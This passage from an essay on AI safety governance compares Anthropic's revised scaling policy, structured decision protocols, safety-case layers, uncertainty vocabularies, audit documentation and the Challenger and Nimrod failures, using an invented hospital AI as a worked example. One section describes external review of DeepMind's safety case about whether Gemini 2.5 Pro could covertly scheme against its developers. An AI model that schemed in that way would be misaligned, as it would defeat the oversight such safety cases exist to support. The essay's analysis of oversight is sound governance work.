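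Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rigid commitments can themselves do harm. If staff think a required safeguard is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Worse, a threshold that triggers a very expensive response gives the company a reason not to find that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund also cite this perverse incentive as one justification for the change. An inspector using a plug gauge doesn't face this incentive unless she would lose her job when a part fails.

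But Karnofsky also supplies some of the best evidence for fixed rules. He believes Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without a policy very much like the old one. Many departments had to cooperate, including some that were busy with other things, and the policy gave them a common requirement that was demanding but achievable. Preparing for the next level had no such effect, because its goals were so distant that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements.

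A simple model explains why a voluntary promise can get a company to install expensive filters but fail to get it to stop work for years. Suppose a company would lose trust worth 4 units by breaking a public promise. If it would gain 3 units by breaking the promise, it keeps it, and if it would gain 10, it breaks it. Anthropic's old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, but a later one let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly.

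Critics reply that the old rules were meant to constrain the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the old levels would have forced Anthropic either to keep its promises, even at great expense, or to admit that it hadn't. The new policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic would judge the strength of its own argument. He expects that a company can always convince itself if a release is important enough. He also objects that the policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release.

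Karnofsky sees an advantage in risk reports that cannot automatically block a release, because the people who write them can be more candid. He and thezvi describe two sides of the same trade-off, since attaching consequences to a finding gives it force but also gives people a reason to distort it. Having an independent reviewer make the finding would ease this trade-off, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

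Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think it is better to admit that a promise won't be kept than to leave it in writing, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now attract less scrutiny. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

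Anthropic's reasons justify giving up a mechanical rule about capability, but not all rules. Anyone can check whether the board has approved a release or an outside reviewer has read the evidence, even if the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic has some rules like this. For example, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on how little the model adds to the risk from competitors. Williams and Freund suggest going further by requiring board approval for every model above a certain capability level and minimum staffing for safety work. Such rules make it harder for one person to quietly decide that a model is safe, though they can't show that it is.

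Such rules are less binding when the company can easily rewrite them. Anthropic published four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026, according to the policy's changelog. Some of the changes may have been minor, but if a company can revise its policy every few weeks, outsiders have to compare versions to know which promises are still in force.

### Scoring first, judging afterwards

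Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise between a fixed rule and expert judgment in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Under their *mediating assessments protocol*, decision-makers first list the few separate questions the decision depends on. Different people then score each question from the facts, independently of one another and preferably by comparison with similar cases. The decision-makers discuss the decision as a whole only after all the scores are in, and they are then free to use their judgment.

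The protocol is meant to delay the overall impression, because people who form one early tend to let it shape how they interpret everything afterwards. The invented hospital's board has already watched five successful demonstrations and may now read the test results more favourably than it should. The board could have started with a list like this one.

| Question | Who scores it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
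| How often do drafts contain serious errors? | Evaluators | The 600 test cases |
| How many of those errors do pharmacists catch? | A pharmacist from another hospital | Planted errors |
| How often do handwritten instructions go wrong now? | Patient safety staff | A sample of past discharges |
| How quickly could the hospital go back to the old method? | Ward managers | A practice shutdown |

The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from research on interviewing. In the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits, as he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted almost nothing. He had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than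 the old impressions had, though far from perfectly. After scoring the traits, interviewers also closed their eyes and gave an intuitive overall rating, which predicted performance as well as the sum did. Later research on hiring also found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones.

That result supports letting people judge the whole after they have scored the parts. It fits poorly with the 136 comparisons, in which people were usually no better than formulas at combining information and often worse. A cautious board could therefore also add up the scores and, if its own view differs from the total, treat the difference as a claim that there is a broken leg, which someone should be able to name. The interview evidence has the same limitation as Meehl's. The army had many recruits and could see how they turned out, whereas an AI developer using the protocol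 would have to trust that it also works for deployment decisions.

Keeping the scores independent takes some care. METR's score for the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report, for example, depended partly on whether METR agreed with the conclusion. Under the protocol, the person scoring the reasoning would not know whether the conclusion was right.

The protocol might have helped before the Challenger launch. Since 1982, NASA had classified the O-ring joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, so it would have belonged on any list of questions. If Boisjoly and Thompson had scored the joint in writing before hearing anyone else's reaction, the managers could still have chosen to launch, but they would have had to overrule a low score that the launch director could read. The flight's readiness papers were several inches thick but did not mention a problem with the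 O-rings.

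## Recording which parts of a decision are evidence and which are judgment

Challenger's readiness papers show that even a long record can omit what a decision depends on. Several professions have written rules for keeping better records. Safety engineers split an argument into layers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have rules for wording uncertain judgments, and auditors must leave papers that someone unfamiliar with the audit could follow.

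### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects a claim to its supporting evidence and assumptions.

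Suppose the invented hospital has now planted 50 serious errors in its assistant's drafts, and its pharmacists have caught 45 of them. Its safety case might begin like this.

| Layer | The invented hospital's version |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Serious errors will reach fewer than 0.1% of patients. |
| Argument | The rate among patients is the rate in drafts multiplied by the share that pharmacists miss. |
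| Evidence | Evaluators found no serious error in 600 test cases. Pharmacists caught 45 of 50 planted errors. |

A critic could accept both pieces of evidence and still reject the claim. For example, if most of the planted errors were doubled doses, the trial provides little evidence about missing drugs, which are harder to spot. With the layers written out, the critic can point to the step that fails.

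Expert opinions also need to be labeled. Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families. One is *expert-derived* evidence, which is structured professional judgment for use where test data or models are incomplete. It includes formal estimates by qualified people, exercises in which staff work through a possible failure, and forecasts. A reviewer judges its quality by how varied the experts' backgrounds are, whether they explained their reasoning, and whether the record shows how uncertain they were and how far they agreed.

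A record can include an expert's opinion as evidence and still separate evidence from judgment if it is worded carefully. "The chief pharmacist estimates that her colleagues will catch 90% of serious errors" is a fact that anyone can check by asking her. That her colleagues *will* catch 90% is a finding, which depends on the assumption that she is good at estimating this. The result of 45 out of 50 also supports the 90% figure, but it belongs in the empirical family. If the record contained only "catch rate: 90%", readers couldn't tell whether the figure came from a trial or a pharmacist's estimate.

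Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 would do badly by these standards. Everyone surveyed worked for one company, and the broad answer options obscured respondents' uncertainty, as METR found when it scored reasoning, information and agreement separately.

Safety cases often have gaps of this kind. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors frequently claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without giving a numerical threshold or showing that the baseline was safe. Many didn't say how recent or independent their evidence was, and at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release.

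### How likely, and how sure

A weather forecaster might put the chance of rain at 50% based on satellite data, while a tourist might give the same figure because she doesn't know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for how probable something is and another for how well supported the claim is. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) reports that its three working groups had previously measured uncertainty in different ways, so their leaders held a meeting in July 2010 to agree on common rules.

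*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two measures of uncertainty, likelihood and confidence. *Likelihood* is a probability, expressed in words that stand for ranges, so "likely" means at least 66%. *Confidence* has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", which authors choose by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. The guidance states that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", and it tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

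Most findings carry only one of the two measures. Authors who give a probability can leave out their confidence if it is high or very high, so readers have to know the rule to interpret the omission. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two facts and give no confidence level. For every finding, they must also write a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind it. This may be the IPCC's most useful rule for AI developers, because it would require them to explain how they got from their tests to a word such as "low".

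The guidance also recommends judging a cause and its effect separately. A pharmacist may be very sure that a doubled dose of blood thinner will harm a patient, but quite unsure how often one will get past her colleagues. A single confidence level for both would hide that difference.

US intelligence agencies have similar rules in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees them. Their analysts must also choose from a fixed list of terms, but the ranges are different. The table gives the narrowest standard term on each scale.

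| Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 0.5% | Exceptionally unlikely | None (the scale starts at 1%) |

Two careful readers could therefore interpret "likely" differently, so a record that uses the word should state its range. Neither scale helps much with rare harms. Serious errors would affect 20 of the invented hospital's patients a year at a rate of 0.05% and 360 at 0.9%, yet both rates are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The IPCC guidance recommends actual probabilities where authors have enough information, and the hospital should give them.

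ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule, because a hurried reader may remember "high" and "attack". The directive never defined the confidence levels, and a research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently as a result. The IPCC ties confidence to evidence and agreement, but authors who see the same evidence and agreement may still choose different levels.

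### The assumptions an argument depends on

The rule in ICD 203 that best fits AI reviews requires analysts to clearly distinguish the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgments. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions.

Analysts don't have to list every assumption. They must state one when it is the "linchpin of an argument" or fills an important gap in the information, which is what a bridging assumption does. They must also explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgment. For the invented hospital, a passage that follows the rule might read:

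> Pharmacists caught 45 of 50 planted errors. We assume they will catch 90% of the assistant's serious errors in ordinary use. We judge the risk to patients to be low, but it would not be low if pharmacists caught fewer than 80% of those errors.

The first sentence is an observation, the second an assumption and the third a judgment. A reviewer could have merged them into the shorter "testing shows that the risk is low", but a critic would then have nothing to check.

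ICD 203 has two other rules that AI reviewers could adopt. Analysts must explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones, and whether new information or different reasoning led to the change. Anthropic's readers needed this explanation when the company raised its misalignment rating in August 2026. Analysts must also tell the people they advise about significant disagreements, such as those between two agencies. The directive also warns against avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. An evaluator who told the hospital's board only that "some risk remains" would be hard to contradict but wouldn't help the board make its decision.

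### Who did the work, and who checked it

The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires them in *AS 1215* to record the procedures they performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. In the version effective from 15 December 2026, the records must also show that the work was performed, who performed it, who reviewed it and on what date. The rule extends to specialists whose work the auditor relies on.

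The standard says the papers must allow an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, along with the evidence and conclusions. The international standard has a similar test. The PCAOB adapted its version from a rule for government audits, and its explanation says that initialled steps on a checklist need proper documentation to support them.

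For the invented hospital, the stranger could be an evaluator from another hospital. She should be able to tell from the file alone who chose the 600 cases, which definition of "serious error" the markers used, and who looked at the borderline drafts. If she has to call someone, the file fails the test. The test is only for clarity, so a clear record of a bad evaluation would pass.

The hospital might need two such strangers, one for the software and one for the medicine, since few people know both.

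### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A board member can sign an excellent record without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more common. Engineers once had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, so a good safety case was reasonable evidence that someone understood the system. Now people write safety cases under greater time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent one that nobody has thought through.

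Their proposal, from August 2026, is that the decision-maker should write a *Personal Understanding Statement*. It claims that she understands the matter well enough to make this particular decision, and it supports the claim with the results of tests. She has to show that she can reason about the safety case, explain it, predict what a change would do to it, challenge it and revise it. For the decision itself, she produces several short documents, including these:

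- a list of the claims her decision depends on, and of those that someone could remove without changing it
- a scenario in which the decision turns out within six months to have been unsafe, traced back to what she most likely misjudged
- a scenario in which the decision is right according to the safety case but would be wrong if the case covered more kinds of harm
- a plain explanation, for someone without technical training, of what she understands and what she doesn't

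She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand, noting how much of each item she grasps and whether her decision depends on it. A board member at the invented hospital may not know how a neural network stores drug names, and she doesn't have to find out, because she needs only the test results. But if she doesn't know where the 90% catch rate comes from, she has to find out, justify relying on someone who does, or decline to decide.

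Some of the proposed tests are harder to pass by bluffing. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and sees whether the decision-maker finds it. In another, the expert changes one fact, and the decision-maker writes down what she expects to follow before hearing the answer.

Nobody has yet tried the method on a real decision. Barrett and colleagues ran a 12-week exercise in which four people played the safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. The company wanted to use an AI agent to write its product code. The team drafted understanding statements and devised tests, but nobody took the tests. A second trial, on the argument that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, was only a sketch.

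The safety case used a probability of 1 in 10,000 in its main claim. In the exercise, the team member who examined the decision recorded that they understood the derivation of that figure "not at all" and that the decision depended on it. They recorded the same two things about the cost of delay. Another member wrote that a good argument "can produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives". These people had worked on the case themselves, so a chief executive who receives it at the end would probably have to admit to understanding less of it.

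This suggests that the register can reveal gaps that a signature would hide. The exercise can't show whether the tests distinguish people who understand from those who don't, or whether decisions improve. Another problem is that, in the plan for RobotCorp, the project group or the decision-maker would assess several of the documents, and people who share a misunderstanding are unlikely to mark it as a mistake.

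### A safety case with no known decision

A record can contain a careful argument without showing how anyone used it. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, studied the case along with the company's safety framework and the model card, a short public description of the model. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they couldn't tell whether the case had been used in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

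DeepMind could legitimately have used this argument to help justify the release or published it only as research, but readers need to know which, and the company could have told them in one sentence. If DeepMind released the model partly because of the argument, a flaw in it is a reason to reexamine the release. Otherwise, the flaw can be addressed in later research, and the release has to be judged on the other reasons DeepMind had for it.

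The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for that sentence. Signing the Code is voluntary, and its chapter on safety covers only the most capable models, those that may pose what EU law calls systemic risk. A signatory may go ahead with such a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must then document three things in a report to the EU's AI Office:

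- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how it made the decision to proceed, including whether input from outside evaluators or others informed it

The Code lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits, so a signatory with lax criteria could document a lax decision without fault. The report also goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary, so reviewers without official access could still be unable to tell what a published safety case was for.

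### One page for the invented hospital

The following record, like the hospital, is invented. It uses the hospital's usual figures and the planted-error trial above.

| Part | Entry | Owner and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | No error marked serious in 600 test cases. Four borderline drafts marked minor (attached). Pharmacists caught 45 of 50 planted errors. | Lead evaluator, 20 March and 17 April |
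| Test conditions | Assistant version 2.1 with the ward's settings. Cases chosen before the first run, all with complete, typed medication lists. Two patients had failing kidneys. Errors planted over two ordinary weeks. | Lead evaluator, 17 April |
| Assumption 1 | The 600 cases are independent and resemble the ward's patients. If not, the 0.5% upper bound for drafts does not hold. | Lead evaluator, 20 April |
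| Assumption 2 | Pharmacists will go on catching 90% of serious errors. Below 80%, the risk is not "low". | Chief pharmacist, 20 April |
| Assumption 3 | The four borderline drafts were minor. If two or more were serious, the risk is not "low". | Marking pharmacist, 20 April |
| Finding | Serious errors will reach no more than about 0.05% of patients, or 2 in 4,000. | Reviewer, 24 April |
| Rating rule | "Low" is under 0.1% of patients, using the upper bound for drafts and the best estimate of the catch rate. | Board, 2 March |
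| Rating | Low. | Reviewer, 24 April |
| Dissent | Night pharmacist: the true catch rate could be 78%, which gives 0.11%. That is not "low". Board member: one serious error outweighs the benefit of 5,000 discharges, so we should hold back. | Each dissenter, 27 April |
| Decision | Use the assistant on one ward for up to 4,000 discharges in the first year. The board sets the harm of one serious error at the benefit of 1,000 discharges. | Chair of the board, 30 April |
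| Conditions of use | A pharmacist checks every draft. No patients with failing kidneys. A new planted-error trial every three months. | Chief pharmacist, 30 April |
| Reopen if | A serious error reaches a patient; pharmacists catch ten or more serious errors in the first 1,000 drafts; they miss more than 10 of 50 planted errors; the supplier changes the model or its settings; or the ward reaches 4,000 discharges. | Patient safety officer, 30 April |

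The first two rows contain evidence, and the rating follows mechanically from the finding and the rule. Everything else is someone's judgment, and the last column lists whom to ask about it. The finding combines a cautious figure for the drafts with a best estimate for the pharmacists, so it has no exact confidence level, which is why it includes the word "about".

Assumption 3 is the most fragile entry, although neither dissenter mentioned it. If there were two serious errors in the 600 cases, the upper bound for drafts would be about 1.05%, and errors could reach 0.105% of patients, just over the cut-off. The board should then not have released the assistant, given its own valuation of harm. A reader who noticed this could ask a second pharmacist to mark the four drafts, which would take a few minutes.

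The trigger of ten caught errors also comes from figures in the record. If the assistant's error rate were at the upper bound of 0.5%, the first 1,000 drafts would contain about five serious errors, and pharmacists would catch four or five. They would catch ten or more only about 2% of the time, so catching that many would be good reason to think the true rate is above the bound.

### The Nimrod safety case

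People who have already decided can fill in a form like this without reconsidering. They choose assumptions that support the decision, write a finding to match, and treat the completed form as if it were the reasoning. Britain's Ministry of Defence learned how dangerous this can be after losing a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct. Over the preceding years, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the plane to find hazards like this one.

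According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to be an independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading the reports properly.

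Barrett and colleagues call a document *pathologically coherent* if it is coherent because it leaves things out. They suggest asking whether awkward facts are missing, whether someone has obscured expert dissent, and whether the argument works only because it draws the system's boundary more narrowly. Their own exercise shows how hard this is to judge. The RobotCorp team couldn't make a case for deploying the coding agent, so it added safeguards and changed the question to whether the company should invest in further controls. That was sensible engineering, but a company could also keep changing the question until it found one it could answer yes to.

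Such records are still useful despite the objection. Whether pharmacists caught 45 of 50 planted errors doesn't depend on the hospital's motive for recording it. A biased author does the most damage by leaving things out, so a remedy is useful if it makes omissions harder to commit or easier to detect.

### Dates, dissent and independent authors

Dated entries can show that people set their standards before they saw the results. In the invented record, the board fixed its rating rule on 2 March and the test results arrived on 20 March, so nobody could have set the cut-off to suit them. Dates would also have let readers of Anthropic's survey see that five employees' answers changed after the company contacted them. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, amendments to the audit rules cut the maximum time auditors have to assemble the final file from 45 days to 14.

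But a date shows only when someone wrote a sentence, and they may have decided long before. The invented hospital's board could have decided during the five demonstrations to buy the assistant, then followed every later step in the proper order. Dates would have helped little in the Nimrod case either, since anyone who read BAE's reports closely could already have found the open hazards.

Recorded dissent is a better protection when somebody disagrees, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. The Nimrod case was harder because so many people shared the same assumption. Junior staff may also prefer not to put their names to an objection. To get around this, the IPCC guidance suggests having every member of a group write down an assessment before the discussion starts. Nobody then has to volunteer as the dissenter, and the group can later see how much people's views changed.

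A board can also record an objection and ignore it, so the record should include the board's reply or what it did in response. When the invented hospital's night pharmacist doubted the catch rate, the board scheduled a trial every three months and set a trigger for reopening the decision. It couldn't do the same for the member who values the harm at 5,000 discharges, because no test result would show whether she or the board is right. The board can only outvote her and record her reasons for the next board.

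Independent authors have less to gain from a favourable conclusion, but they also have fewer chances to notice problems. The reviewers of DeepMind's case warn that developers who write their own safety cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. Waymo has a separate internal team write its safety case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this made no difference because the adviser didn't read the documents. Haddon-Cave also criticised outsourcing safety cases to people remote from the aircraft. He wanted shorter documents, which he proposed to call risk cases, with more involvement from those who operated the equipment.

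The invented hospital could let its own pharmacists and evaluators write the record and have an outsider look for flaws in it. It could also give everyone who has to sign the planted-error test from Barrett and colleagues. If someone changed 0.05% to 0.005% in the board's copies, a careful reader would notice that the new figure doesn't match 2 patients in 4,000. A reviewer who had not read the reports, as happened at QinetiQ, would probably miss it. The test would catch inattention more reliably than bias, and the hospital would have to correct the figure before the vote.

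The Nimrod's managers also had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another of the aircraft, XV227. Haddon-Cave considered this a missed opportunity to look again at the danger from the ducts. If the safety case had included the condition "reopen if a duct fails", someone would have had to reassess the hazard nearly two years before the fire.
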